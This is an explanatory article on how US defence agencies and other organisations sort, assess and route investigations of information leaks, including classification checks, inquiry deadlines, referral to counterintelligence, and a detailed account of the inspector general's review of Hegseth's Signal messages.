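# How organisations route the investigation of internal information leaks

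## What counts as a leak and who may investigate it

An information leak happens when information reaches someone not authorised to hold it, whether a person released it deliberately or by mistake. Ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies all suffer leaks, and few of them leave the response to a single office. One office secures the material, another judges how sensitive it is, a third looks for the source, and part of the case may go to the police and public prosecutors. Routing means deciding who takes which part. A handoff is the transfer of all or part of a case from one unit or authority to another. Much of the published guidance comes from the US government, which usually calls a leak an "unauthorized disclosure", but companies face the same decisions. These companies include AI developers, whose model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) an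 insider or intruder can copy like any other file.

*Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a survey for the US Congress, notes that American law does not define "leak" and that scholars have not agreed on a definition. The survey uses the word for intentional disclosures by insiders to the media or the public. It quotes the legal scholar David Pozen, whose narrower working definition also requires that the insider act outside any formal process and expect to stay anonymous. DISA, the Pentagon's information technology agency, uses the word more broadly and counts a data spill, in which protected information moves to a less protected level, as a kind of leak. The broad sense is more useful for routing investigations because, when a document turns up outside an organisation, nobody yet knows whether someone sent it,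 lost it or stole it. Investigators could not apply a definition that depends on intent until they had found out which of these happened.

Authorisation requires more than rank or a security clearance. *Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information for DoD and Industry*, a Center for Development of Security Excellence training guide for Pentagon staff and contractors, says a person must meet three conditions before receiving classified information: a favourable finding of eligibility at the right level, a signed non-disclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. A cleared colleague or superior with no need to know is an unauthorised recipient, so a leak can happen entirely inside one building.

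Exposure is a looser condition than a leak. It means outsiders could have reached the information, whether or not there is any sign that one of them took it. A personnel file left on an open web server for a weekend is an exposure even if nobody opened it.

### How information gets out

In a deliberate disclosure, someone with lawful access gives material to an outsider, as the US soldier Chelsea Manning did in giving WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. In an accidental exposure, an employee exposes material without meaning to, for example by opening a secret file on an ordinary network or leaving a classified page on the photocopier. Material is lost when nobody knows where it is. A folder left on a train, for example, may have been thrown away or may have reached a journalist.

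Theft by an outsider begins with a physical or electronic break-in. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) give the example of attackers who block an organisation's computers with ransomware and also copy its files. Espionage is gathering or passing information to help a foreign power, as when an engineer photographs designs for a foreign intelligence officer. It can overlap with the other kinds, since a spy may be a trusted employee or an intruder, or may pick up what somebody else lost.

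The kind of leak affects which law applies. The United States has no single statute against disclosing government secrets, and according to Mulligan and Elsea, the charge depends on what the person disclosed, to whom, and with what intent. The most severe penalties are for spying for a foreign government. But the Espionage Act, the main American statute on leaks, also covers people who mishandle defence information through gross negligence or fail to report its loss promptly. An employee who loses a folder of defence information and doesn't report it may therefore commit an offence without intending anyone to read it.

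Investigators often know at first only that information has got out, so there is a case for reporting every kind of leak through the same channel. The US Department of Defense moved in that direction in 2014, when it grouped media leaks, espionage and certain other offences as "serious security incidents". The aim, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Leaks Now Termed “Serious Security Incidents”* (2014), was to standardise the procedures for preventing, identifying, investigating and reporting them. A common heading brings the reports together but does not make one office competent to investigate them all.

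### The units with a claim on a case

Most reports go first to the security office, which can act at once because it doesn't need a court's permission to lock up a document, isolate a computer or start asking what happened. *Loss or possible compromise*, from the online text of US federal regulations (eCFR), describes a typical process, in which the security officer opens an inquiry to determine the cause, place responsibility and take corrective measures. When a leak involves computer systems, technical staff known as incident handlers share the work. Nelson and colleagues assign them to verify that an incident has occurred, collect evidence and limit the damage.

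The information owner, not the security office, has the authority to decide how sensitive a piece of information is. For US classified information, the owner is the original classification authority, the official who first judged what damage a disclosure would do. The owner knows what project or source the document could reveal, which a security officer may be unable to tell from reading it. At the US Export-Import Bank, under eCFR's *Enforcement and investigation procedures*, the agency that originated the information therefore evaluates how serious a disclosure is. It considers, among other things, whether the disclosure endangers a current operation and how much the policy behind that operation would have to change.

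Counterintelligence units investigate and counter foreign intelligence services. DCSA's *Counterintelligence and Insider Threat*, a page from the Pentagon's agency for security vetting and counterintelligence, describes their work as identifying, assessing and disrupting foreign intelligence threats to the agency, its cleared workforce and the companies that hold clearances. Such a unit can compare a missing file with what it knows of a foreign service's interests and methods, whereas a security officer may see the same file as another careless loss.

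Unlike employers, criminal investigators (police, military detectives or the FBI) can make arrests, take evidence to a prosecutor and, with a court's permission, search a home or seize a private phone. An inspector general is an internal watchdog with its own legal authority to investigate the organisation, so it can examine the conduct of senior managers and the security office.

Lawyers rarely look for the source of a leak, but they determine what investigators may lawfully do, and they bring or defend any civil case. FindLaw's *Loss, possible compromise or unauthorized disclosure* reproduces a US rule requiring agency heads to ensure that their staff coordinate with legal counsel before any formal action beyond a reprimand. Human resources departments run the disciplinary process and keep records of who joined, moved or left, and when. Nelson and colleagues expect them to take part if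 the organisation suspects an employee of deliberately causing an incident.

Public affairs staff speak for the organisation, and a careless comment to a reporter can confirm that a leaked document is genuine. They also know what the organisation has already made public. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), the official in charge of intelligence and security consults the head of public affairs, among others, to find out whether material in the press was officially released. Without this check, investigators may spend weeks looking for the source of material the organisation released itself.

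### Why the work stays divided

The main obstacle to giving one unit all of these powers is that some of them interfere with each other. An employer can order its staff to answer questions and discipline those who refuse, but police in most democracies cannot force a suspect to talk. American courts generally exclude from a criminal trial any statement that a public employer forced from the accused by threatening dismissal. An internal investigator who extracts a confession this way may therefore spoil the prosecution. To prevent this, the Export-Import Bank's rule requires the bank to consult the Justice Department before compelling or inducing an employee to cooperate. The department helps to work out a procedure that leaves criminal proceedings possible.

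The amount of proof required also differs. A criminal conviction in the United States requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while employers commonly act on what is more likely than not, and sometimes on less. Under the same Export-Import Bank rule, employees lose access to classified information if the bank finds that they knowingly took part in an unauthorised disclosure, or if they refuse to cooperate with the investigation, even though those who refuse may have leaked nothing. An organisation can defend that outcome as a precaution, because access to secrets is a condition of the job, not a right, but no prosecutor could use such a refusal as proof of guilt. The Department of Defense's *Management of Serious Security Incidents Involving Classified Information* (2014) accordingly treats criminal proceedings, civil suits and disciplinary action as separate ways of holding people accountable.

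The office that investigates a leak may have a conflict of interest. Leaks come from senior as well as junior staff. The prosecutions that Mulligan and Elsea review include those of General David Petraeus, for a disclosure to his biographer, and Donald Sachtleben, a former FBI agent, for telling the Associated Press about a foiled bomb plot. Even when the source is a junior employee, the security office may have an interest in the outcome, because the investigation could find that its own safeguards failed. An inspector general or an outside authority does not have that conflict, but will usually know less about the material and the people.

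The units also have different aims. A security officer wants to cut off a suspect's access the same day. A counterintelligence officer may prefer to leave the suspect in place for a while to learn who is receiving the information, and a detective wants evidence that will hold up in court. Each aim can defeat the others if the units act without talking to each other. The Department of Defense therefore requires investigations of serious incidents to integrate security, counterintelligence and law enforcement interests. Outside the military, the US cyber agency CISA gives similar advice on insider threats. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes a single team of security, human resources, legal, information technology and operations staff. In both arrangements, the units keep their separate powers and share what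 they know.

### Three questions that sort a case

Three questions decide where a case goes:

- Does the material need protection?
- Was it releasable, meaning that the organisation could properly give it to the audience that received it, or had already published it?
- Who has the authority to investigate?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because if the material is harmless, or the organisation released it officially, there may be nobody to look for. Newspaper publication does not count as official release, and in the American system classified information stays classified after it appears in print until an official decides otherwise. Containment has to start before any of the three questions is answered. The Center for Development of Security Excellence tells staff to secure the material first and, after a spill, to disconnect the computer but delete nothing, because investigators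 will need the evidence.

It is hard to determine who has authority to investigate a leak because people use the word "jurisdiction" for three different things. The first is a unit's remit, the share of the work that its organisation has assigned to it. The second is an agency's legal authority, the powers that legislation gives it. The third is the reach of a country's law, which determines whether the conduct is a crime there and whose courts can try it. The United Kingdom's Official Secrets Act of 1989, for example, makes it a crime to pass on or keep many classes of government information, and commentators whom Mulligan and Elsea cite contrast its breadth with the American patchwork of statutes.

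The remedy depends on which of these is in dispute. A superior can quickly settle a disagreement about remit; in the Pentagon, an under secretary assigns the investigation when responsibility is unclear. If the investigation requires a legal power that the security officer lacks, such as the power to search a house, a superior cannot grant it, and the case needs to be referred to an agency that has it. That agency may in turn need another government's help if the evidence or the suspect is abroad.

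An invented case shows how the questions work together. A national ports agency circulates an internal memo about security at one of its harbours. The memo gives the budget for new fences and the night hours when no guard patrols the eastern quay. A newspaper then prints both.

The agency starts with the branch that wrote the memo, since that branch is the information owner. The branch isn't worried about the budget, but a thief could use the patrol hours that night, so it changes the rota by lunchtime without waiting to learn who talked to the newspaper.

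The press office then checks what the agency has already released. The fence budget was in last year's annual report, so that half of the story is not a leak. The agency has never published the patrol hours, but in March the harbour master gave them to six shipping companies, which had promised to keep them confidential. The agency could release the hours to those companies but not to the newspaper. The possible sources now include people who have never worked for the agency.

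The authority to investigate is now split among several bodies. The agency's security office can ask its own staff who opened the memo and whom they sent it to. It has no authority over the employees of a shipping company, though the agency's lawyers can write to the companies about their promise. If computer records show that an intruder copied the memo from a mailbox, the agency needs the police, who can demand records that the agency has no power to obtain. If the trail leads to a company office in another country, the police need help from the authorities there. If the head of the security office was the first person to forward the memo, that office should hand the case to the inspector general before it questions anyone else.

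## Establishing what was exposed and whether it had been released

Organisations start sorting a leak by identifying the exact passages that got out. A newspaper may describe a secret report across two pages but quote only one sentence of it, and that sentence may not be secret. When classified information appears in the media, the Department of Defense's information security manual calls for a notice giving the date, place and author of the item, the specific information disclosed, its classification level and the official with authority over its classification. It also covers how far the information had circulated and how many people had access to it. A short first version goes out as quickly as possible, and the details follow.

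The document's markings help only if its writer applied them properly. American classified documents carry a banner at the top and bottom of each page showing the document's highest classification level, and a separate mark on each paragraph. The paragraph marks let an investigator see at once whether the published sentence was secret. Without them, the whole document counts as classified at the banner level, as the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, explains in its report on the Defense Secretary's use of the messaging app Signal. Trivial details then have the same formal status as sensitive ones, and somebody who knows the subject has to separate the two by hand.

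Only a few people should make this comparison. The Pentagon manual suggests that, once a leak is widely known, senior officials consider reminding staff not to view or download the material on unclassified computers. Employees who did so would copy classified text onto machines not approved for it, creating more spills for the security office to clean up.

### Accuracy, classification and prior release

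The first factor the manual lists for deciding whether to bring in criminal investigators is the story's accuracy. If a reporter's source made a passage up, it reveals no secret. But stories are often partly right. A reporter may have the wrong price for a secret radar but be right that it exists, so the organisation has to check each claim separately. Errors can also help identify the source. If a wrong figure in the story appears in only one draft of a document, the reporter probably saw that draft.

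The information owner then decides whether the passage met the conditions for classification. Under Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on classified information, the information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The classifying official must also expect disclosure to cause damage that he or she can identify or describe. The expected damage sets the level: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The owner usually has a written guide to which facts about a programme need protection and at what level. Classification can also expire on a date or event that officials set when they classify the information. Otherwise, it ends automatically after 25 years unless someone acts to prevent it.

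Information that fails this test is not necessarily public. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), a companion to the Signal report, explains that the department's information is public only if the department has cleared it for release. Staff must protect everything else, including unclassified material that a law or government-wide policy requires them to safeguard, such as some personal and commercial data. If the owner finds that someone wrongly stamped a leaked paragraph Secret, there may be no classified leak to refer, but a manager may still have to deal with a breach of ordinary handling rules. Owners may be reluctant to reach that finding because it can mean admitting that their own marking was wrong.

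Finally, the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security works with the head of public affairs to check whether the information had already been released, unless the branch reporting the leak has done so. They need evidence that the information was published and that someone with proper authority approved its release. For example, if a general had described a secret programme at a press conference without clearance, a transcript would not prove that anyone entitled to release the information had agreed.

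The case may close if every passage turns out to be false, wrongly classified or officially released. Perhaps more often, the findings narrow the case. If only one paragraph of a leaked report was accurate, secret and unreleased, investigators can concentrate on the people who had access to that paragraph, who may be far fewer than those who saw the rest. For a media leak, the findings also help the Department of Defense complete the questionnaire that goes to the Justice Department with a referral.

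### Releasable to whom

American markings show some of the limits on who may receive a document. NOFORN means staff may not release the material to foreign nationals. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, permits release to those countries. "REL TO USA, FVEY" covers the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The source list in the Signal report includes a planning document for the first day of air strikes in Yemen, marked Secret but releasable to the Five Eyes. It also includes an email with the same title, marked Secret and NOFORN. A British officer with the right clearance and a need to know could properly hold the planning document, but if the same officer had a copy of the email, that would suggest a leak, even if it contained many of the same facts. An investigator therefore needs to know which document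 a fact came from before treating an ally's possession of it as suspicious.

Publication requires a separate review. The 2017 text of a Department of Defense (2014) instruction divides this review between a central Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review and the department's branches. The branches can clear information that does not fall into certain listed categories, and may delegate that power to the lowest level competent to judge what publication would reveal. Their reviewers look for classified information, details that would help an adversary plan, and technology the department does not want to pass on.

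A clearance in the central office's files is good evidence that a later "leak" was an official release. The lack of one is weaker evidence that the release was not official, because a branch may have cleared the material itself, so someone has to ask the branch too.

### Why staff do not comment

Pentagon staff who see classified information in the media, or are approached by a reporter about it, must not say anything that would confirm it is accurate. They report the matter and discuss it only with people who have the clearance and the need to know. Without official confirmation, a foreign intelligence service has only a newspaper's claim, often from an unnamed source, and cannot be sure it is true.

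Denials cause trouble more slowly, because if a press office denied every false story and declined to comment on the true ones, reporters would soon learn to treat "no comment" as confirmation. The safer practice is to neither confirm nor deny any story, true or false, although the organisation then has to leave some false and damaging stories uncorrected.

The Department of the Air Force's *Information Security Program* (2022) reprints the Pentagon manual with the service's own additions. When the government cannot recover leaked material, for example because it has appeared in a press story or on a public website, staff must classify their report on the leak at the same level as the material. A report that separates the true parts of a story from the false ones could be more useful to an adversary than the story itself.

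Investigating a leak can itself confirm that the leaked information is accurate. If agents interview forty engineers about an article, the engineers will reasonably conclude that the article was right. Under the Pentagon manual, officials should therefore consider how much an investigation would add to the damage before they open one.

### Harmless facts in combination

Checking a leak one sentence at a time can miss what the sentences reveal together. A notice cancelling a regiment's leave, an order for desert boots and a schedule of vaccinations might each be harmless, but together they could show where the regiment is going and roughly when. American rules allow an original classification authority to classify a combination of facts even when each fact on its own is unclassified.

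The information owner therefore has to see everything that leaked, not just the extracts that look sensitive. Checking for prior release is also harder, because the organisation may have published each item separately but never together. Taken too far, this reasoning could justify secrecy for almost anything. One safeguard is the ordinary condition for classification, which is that the owner should be able to describe the damage the combination would do.

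### Damage assessment and the search for the source

Once officials know that a compromise has occurred, the Air Force's text of the Pentagon manual requires them to determine how serious the damage is and try to limit it, recovering the material if possible. They must also identify the source of the leak and the reason for it, to prevent another.

These duties require different people and take different amounts of time. A radar engineer can judge whether an enemy could use a leaked frequency, and can often change the frequency without knowing who disclosed it. The search for the source may take years or fail, and if the damage assessment had to wait for it, the enemy could keep using the information. The two groups still need to share some findings, since the harm depends heavily on who received the material and how widely they passed it on.

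Damage assessment, which examines the harm a particular disclosure has caused or may still cause, is also distinct from the original decision to classify, which rests on a prediction of the harm disclosure could cause. Disclosing a Secret document may cause little harm if the adversary already knew its contents. But a disclosure can be unsafe even if, by luck, no harm results, a point that became important in the Signal case.

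### When the discloser owns the information

American forces attacked the Houthis in Yemen on 15 March 2025. About two hours before the first strikes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a timetable of the strikes to a Signal group with 19 members, one of whom was the editor-in-chief of *The Atlantic*. The magazine reported that the president's national security adviser had invited him. In its first article, on 24 March, the magazine withheld operational details that it thought might be classified. Several officials from the chat then indicated publicly that nothing in it was classified, and the magazine printed the details on 26 March.

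The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine Hegseth's use of Signal. The inspector general's office released its report, DODIG-2026-021, on 4 December 2025 (McBrien, 2025, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth’s Signal Use*).

The DoD Office of Inspector General began much as the ordinary procedure would suggest, by comparing exact passages from Hegseth's message, sent at 11:44 a.m., with an email the head of US Central Command had sent the previous evening. The message substantially restated details from the email, including aircraft types and the times of launches and strikes. Both also contained the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operations security).

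Checking the accuracy of the published chat was harder, because the department gave the office only a partial copy. Hegseth declined an interview and would not give investigators access to his phone. Screenshots taken on 27 March lacked the strike messages, which Signal had deleted automatically. The department also declined to supply a fuller version that White House lawyers had compiled, saying it was not a Defense Department record. The inspector general had to rely partly on *The Atlantic*'s transcript, which became the main evidence of what was exposed.

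A Pentagon lawyer said his office considered that transcript less reliable because it lacked at least one message that appeared in Hegseth's screenshots. The objection matters little for the central passage, because Hegseth had confirmed in a written statement that he sent the 11:44 message.

The inspector general found that Central Command had properly classified its email as Secret and NOFORN. The command's guide classifies the operational movement of aircraft as Secret, and the email's banners were marked accordingly. Its paragraphs weren't marked individually, so everything in it counted as Secret and NOFORN. In April, a Central Command official confirmed that the information was still classified and knew of no request to declassify it.

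The passage was accurate and matched classified information, nobody had cleared it for public release, and a journalist without a clearance had received it. For an ordinary officer, these findings would probably have settled the matter. Under the Department of the Air Force's text of the manual, classified information also counts as compromised once someone sends it over a circuit not approved for it.

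Hegseth answered that he was an original classification authority, with sole discretion over whether the information needed protection. He wrote that he had made an unclassified summary from "non-specific general details" that were either unclassified or safe for him to declassify. He said the message named no targets or locations, and the movements it described would have been apparent to any observer in the area. He said he wanted to alert colleagues who would soon notify partner nations and, within hours, give interviews.

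The inspector general accepted that Hegseth had the authority he claimed. Under the executive order and the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), his judgement takes precedence over that of Central Command's commander, and only the president can overrule it. The report therefore describes what Hegseth sent as sensitive, nonpublic information that "he determined did not require classification", which attributes the determination to him without endorsing it. The inspector general also described the department's four established routes to declassification and its rule that staff mark information as declassified before handling it as unclassified, but based the findings of non-compliance against Hegseth on other rules.

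One of those rules bars staff from using personal devices for official business or unapproved messaging apps for nonpublic information. Hegseth had broken it whether or not the timetable was classified. The inspector general also found that he and his office had failed to keep the messages as official records. Federal law requires officials to forward a complete copy of such messages to an official account within 20 days.

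The Pentagon lawyer replied that the screenshots taken on 27 March fell within the time limit, and that another member of the chat had set the deletion timer. He also cited Hegseth's travel and workload. The inspector general published the reply but did not adopt it, because no documents came with it. The timing defence is weak because the strike messages had already been deleted by 27 March, which made a complete copy impossible.

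Hegseth and the inspector general also disagreed about the risk of harm. Hegseth wrote that no detail in the message would have endangered the troops or the mission, and that the mission succeeded. The inspector general argued that if the Houthis had obtained the timetable, they might have countered the American aircraft or moved people and equipment out of the way. The mission's success does not rule out that risk, because Hegseth sent the times before the strikes were over. His stronger point is that the message left out the targets, but the Houthis could still have taken cover if they had known the launch and strike times.

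Hegseth's spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration". Defense One (2025) disputed this, citing the finding on personal devices and unapproved apps. The claim is hard to defend even on classification, because the inspector general had established only who was entitled to decide, without establishing whether the decision was sound. The evaluation also did not try to establish whether anyone had broken criminal law.

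The sorting procedure relies on the information owner to answer independently about the leaked material. In the Signal case, Hegseth both owned the information and disclosed it, and the inspector general's account of his decision rests on a statement Hegseth wrote four months later. If he had marked and dated the summary before sending it, he could have shown that he decided beforehand. He spent that day in a secure room with several approved means of communication, which the inspector general noted he could have used to send the same update, even if overseeing an attack left him no time for such formalities.

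When the owner ranks lower, the Pentagon can avoid the conflict by having a superior with classification authority decide instead. Hegseth had no such superior within the department, and the inspector general had no power to overrule him on classification. The inspector general could still hold him to the rules on phones, messaging apps and records, because those applied whatever he decided about classification.

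## The first inquiry and the choice of investigating unit

The Signal case went to an inspector general because the leaders of a Senate committee requested an investigation. Most investigations of American military leaks start at a lower level, with a short inquiry in the unit where the leak happened. The officer who runs the inquiry must decide within days whether the case can stay in the unit or needs counterintelligence officers or detectives. The rules are in Enclosure 6 of Volume 3 of DoD Manual 5200.01, the Pentagon's information security manual.

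Several versions of Volume 3 are in circulation, including Change 2 of 2013 and Change 3 of 2020. The current one is Change 4 of 17 January 2025, according to *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list kept by the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called. Change 4 seems not to have altered the inquiry rules. The department's manual on original classification authority, which took effect the same day, cancelled only two paragraphs of Volume 3, one in the enclosure on training and one on the information owner's duties after a compromise. According to the department's summary, the matching change to Volume 1 also removed only language on classification authority and classification guides. The 2020 wording of the inquiry rules should therefore still apply. The Department of the Air Force reprints that wording in full and marks its own additions, which are often stricter.

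### Infractions, violations, compromises and losses

An infraction is a breach of the security rules that does not lose or expose classified information and could not reasonably be expected to. A violation is a knowing, wilful or negligent breach that loses or exposes classified information or could be expected to. A compromise is a violation in which the information reaches an unauthorised person. A loss occurs when nobody can find or account for the material, for example when an audit finds an empty folder in a safe.

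The Air Force's incident log comes with invented sample entries. In one, staff set the alarm on a secure room but did not engage the high-security lock. The alarm's logs showed that nobody went in before the next morning, so the incident was an infraction. In another, an employee's online résumé contained Top Secret information. That was a negligent violation, and the employee lost network access for five days.

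The definitions leave a gap because they depend on both a person's carelessness and the result. If thieves take a locked bag from a courier who followed every rule, the loss is too serious to be an infraction, but the courier disregarded nothing, so it isn't a violation either. The Air Force partly avoids this problem by recording the cause separately, as inadvertent, negligent or wilful. It also counts every data spill as a violation, however quickly technicians clean it up. Elsewhere an inquiry officer has more discretion over the label, which matters because an infraction does not require an in-depth investigation.

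### The ten-day inquiry

Every incident calls for an inquiry, an investigation or both. An inquiry is a short examination to establish whether classified information went missing and whether unauthorised people had, or could have had, access to it. The officer in charge categorises the incident, identifies the cause and the people responsible if possible, and recommends any further steps. An investigation is a longer examination of a violation that an inquiry could not resolve or that warrants closer scrutiny anyway. Both are administrative, so they can lead to discipline or loss of access but not to a criminal conviction.

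Anyone who finds classified material out of place reports it to the head of the unit and its security manager. A person who thinks either of them was responsible can report to the next level of command instead.

The head of the unit or the security manager then opens an inquiry, generally at the lowest level possible. Local staff know who uses which safe and can often settle a minor case quickly. They also know each other, so nobody involved in the incident may lead the inquiry, and preferably the security manager should not either. The Air Force bars the security manager from leading it. Its commanders must appoint the inquiry officer in writing, normally within three duty days, and should try to find someone who ranks at least as high as the suspects, because a junior officer may not press a senior one very hard.

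The inquiry officer has ten duty days, about two working weeks, and should ask for an extension if that is too short. The report should establish the facts and suggest how to prevent a repeat, but not recommend punishment, because a commander or manager decides on discipline. Witnesses may be less afraid to talk to an officer who has no say over penalties, although the commander will still read what they said.

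An investigating officer, unlike an inquiry officer, may recommend discipline. The manual requires someone senior enough for the case and able to investigate effectively, who should gather evidence in a form that a legal or disciplinary hearing could accept. It sets no such standard for an inquiry. If the case becomes an investigation, someone may have to repeat the inquiry officer's informal interviews after the witnesses have had weeks to think about their answers.

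Many violations go no further than the first inquiry. It can settle the case, including any penalties, if the officer can establish how the incident happened, what information, if any, was compromised, and what staff did to find any missing material. The officer also has to establish whether the information was properly classified, whether anyone had officially released it, and whether there are leads to the person responsible.

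Finding out whether the information is still properly classified could now take longer. Before the Department of Defense's 2025 manual, the information owner had 72 hours to tell the unit whether the classification still stood. Under the new manual, the owner must still review the classification immediately, but reports the result after completing the damage or impact assessment. The department's target for a damage assessment is six months at most. An inquiry officer who has ten days will need to phone the owner to ask for an early answer.

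### Which unit takes the case

Officials must first consider whether a leak is a counterintelligence matter. If they suspect that someone compromised information deliberately, or that a foreign intelligence service or international terrorist group is involved, they must immediately tell the military counterintelligence unit that covers them. They may not begin or continue their own inquiry unless they have fully coordinated it with that unit. Suspicion of a deliberate act is enough, even with no sign of a foreign power, because nobody can tell at first whom a deliberate leaker is working for. The case of a sergeant who posts a secret diagram to win an argument online therefore goes to counterintelligence.

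If the incident seems to be a crime other than espionage, officials report it immediately to military criminal investigators. For example, a thief might steal a laptop to sell it, without knowing that it holds secret files. If the investigators take the case, the unit must coordinate with them before continuing its own inquiry. In the Air Force, the Office of Special Investigations handles both espionage and ordinary crime, so mistaking one for the other matters less there. The Air Force is also stricter about the unit's own inquiry. If officials suspect a deliberate compromise or foreign involvement, they need the agreement of the local Special Investigations commander, or the special agent in charge, to start or continue an inquiry.

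If neither suspicion arises, the case stays with the unit, even if it happened entirely on computers. Technical staff run the network and know how to isolate a machine, but the security manager leads the response and is responsible for resolving the case promptly. *DoD Info Security Program Changes*, a briefing from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence on the new manual, lists the explicit mention of the security manager's role in data spills as one of the changes. Stating the role explicitly makes sense because a technician may consider a spill over once the file is off the network, whereas a security manager also has to find out who read it and why someone sent it.

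Some incidents are handled differently. When classified material arrives badly packed or over the wrong circuit, the receiving office judges whether a compromise occurred. If so, it tells the sending office, which must open the inquiry and notify the information owner. This means the office where the mistake happened investigates its own conduct. When a person with access to secrets goes absent without leave, the unit looks for signs that the secrets are at risk and calls counterintelligence if it finds any. The host unit's rules apply to contractors working on a base. The unit's security manager sends the results of an inquiry to the contractor's employer, which normally decides on discipline. Further reporting rules cover allied information and secrets that belong to several agencies.

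### The stop rule

The first sign of a crime often appears after the inquiry has begun. When an officer finds signs of a crime or a counterintelligence matter, all work on the inquiry must stop until the officer has coordinated with the criminal investigators or counterintelligence. If they accept the case, the inquiry cannot resume without their agreement, and the organisation that received the case is recorded in the report. If they decline, the inquiry must continue, and the name and organisation of the official who declined are recorded instead.

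The manual gives no reason for recording the name, but doing so lets others check whether the right person saw the evidence. Without a name, an inquiry officer could write "counterintelligence not interested" after an informal conversation, and nobody could verify it. Others can also ask the named official to explain the decision, and the inquiry officer knows whom to call if new evidence turns up.

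There is little evidence on how the stop rule works in practice, so one can only infer its effects from its wording. Its main benefit is that it keeps an untrained investigator from alerting a suspect. If a major from the same office asks an analyst to explain a missing file, the analyst may delete his messages, and counterintelligence may lose the chance to watch whom he meets. Or the major may spoil a prosecution by forcing a confession. The rule also protects the inquiry officer, because a commander who wants to keep an embarrassing case quiet has no authority to let the inquiry continue without notifying counterintelligence.

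The delay has no fixed limit, because the manual sets no deadline for counterintelligence or the detectives to say yes or no. The inquiry officer has ten duty days, but the manual does not specify whether they stop running while the officer waits. Meanwhile, nobody in the unit interviews witnesses, and the officer's recommendations for fixing a faulty procedure are also delayed.

The rule is less clear about how much else has to stop. It covers "all actions associated with the inquiry or investigation", which need not include containment. Under other parts of the manual, technicians are to isolate affected computers, and under the 2025 manual, information owners are to take countermeasures as quickly as possible. The sensible reading is that this work continues. But an inquiry officer would do well to consult the other unit before anyone wipes a drive or suspends a suspect's account, since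 either step could spoil a criminal case.

The information owner may also learn of the problem late. An official who finds that a compromise occurred must ordinarily notify the owner immediately, without waiting for further investigations to finish. Under the stop rule, however, the notice goes out after coordination with the other unit. The two requirements are compatible if coordination takes an afternoon, but if it takes three weeks, the people who could limit the damage may not know about the leak during that time.

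### How a case gets the wrong label

The stop rule depends on the inquiry officer recognising a suspicious fact, and the officer may never have run an inquiry before. Email is the most common cause of data spills, and an officer who has heard of many such accidents will tend to expect another. A deliberate leaker can therefore easily claim to have attached the wrong file by mistake.

A case wrongly labelled an "infraction" may also get less scrutiny. In the Air Force, the local security office must give a formal inquiry report a technical review before the commander can close the case. An infraction with no loss or compromise may need only a memorandum signed by the unit's security manager, though the security office must first be consulted about keeping the inquiry informal.

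An officer can also err the other way and treat a tired clerk's mistake as espionage. That stops the inquiry, takes up counterintelligence officers' time and may leave the clerk under suspicion for weeks. But if the other unit replies quickly, the inquiry can resume where it left off, so a false alarm usually does less harm than missing a spy, who may go on copying files for years. The stop rule's low threshold is therefore reasonable, but only if the units that receive referrals answer promptly.

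### A file on the wrong network

An invented case at an Army depot shows how quickly the label can change. On Monday 2 March 2026, an analyst uses the unclassified network to email a colleague a Secret spreadsheet showing which missile batteries are short of spare parts. The colleague, who has the clearance and the need to know, sees the marking and calls the security manager.

Technicians isolate both computers and the mail server before the nightly backup can copy the file. They treat the affected drives as Secret. The security manager tells the information owner the same day, because data spill rules require an immediate report.

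On Tuesday 3 March, the depot's commander appoints a major from another branch to run the inquiry. If the ten duty days run from her appointment, her report is due on 17 March. The analyst tells her that he meant to send an unclassified list with a similar name, and she finds both files in his folder. Because the network was not approved for secrets, the spreadsheet counts as compromised even though only a cleared colleague seems to have received it. By Friday she has drafted a report that describes a negligent violation and recommends clearer file names.

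On Monday 9 March, the technicians send her the mail server's log and the file's history. The analyst had sent a blind copy to a private address, after removing the word "Secret" from the file's name the evening before. Attaching the wrong file by mistake could explain the blind copy but not the name change.

The major stops work that afternoon and reports the case to Army counterintelligence, because the compromise now looks deliberate. She cancels her Tuesday interview with the analyst. The technicians were about to overwrite the drives and reuse them, as the manual allows after a Secret spill, but counterintelligence asks them to wait.

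Counterintelligence accepts the case on Thursday 12 March. The major notes the referral in her report and cannot resume her inquiry without the unit's agreement. The analyst keeps his access for now so that agents can see whom he contacts. The information owner, who has known about the spill since the first day, sends spare parts to the weakest batteries, which makes the list less useful to anyone who has it.

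In April, the agents find that the private address belongs to a parts dealer who had promised the analyst a job. They find no link to a foreign government and pass the case to the Army's criminal investigators.

If counterintelligence had declined on 12 March, the major would have recorded the official's name. She would then have needed to call the criminal investigators, because sending secrets to a private address may be a crime no matter who receives them. She could have gone back to her own inquiry and asked for an extension only if the investigators had also declined.

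The major followed the rules throughout, but her draft of 6 March was wrong. She had accepted a plausible story before seeing the log, and if she had submitted the draft that Friday, the case could have ended with a reprimand. The manual's ten-day limit encourages speed, and the manual contains no instruction for inquiry officers to obtain computer records before settling on a label.

### When the leak is in the press

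For a leak in the media, the branch of the department that reports it must also state what it proposes to do next. It can take no further action, open an administrative investigation, refer the case to military criminal investigators, or ask the under secretary for intelligence and security to refer it to the Justice Department. The Department of Defense lists six factors for deciding whether to seek an additional investigation by the military's own detectives or, through the Justice Department, by the FBI:

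- the accuracy of the published information
- the damage to national security, including whether the leak compromised sensitive parts of current classified projects, or intelligence sources or methods
- how widely the information had circulated inside and outside the department, and how many people are known to have had access
- how far an investigation would add to the damage
- whether there are any leads
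- whether officials can reasonably expect more disclosures

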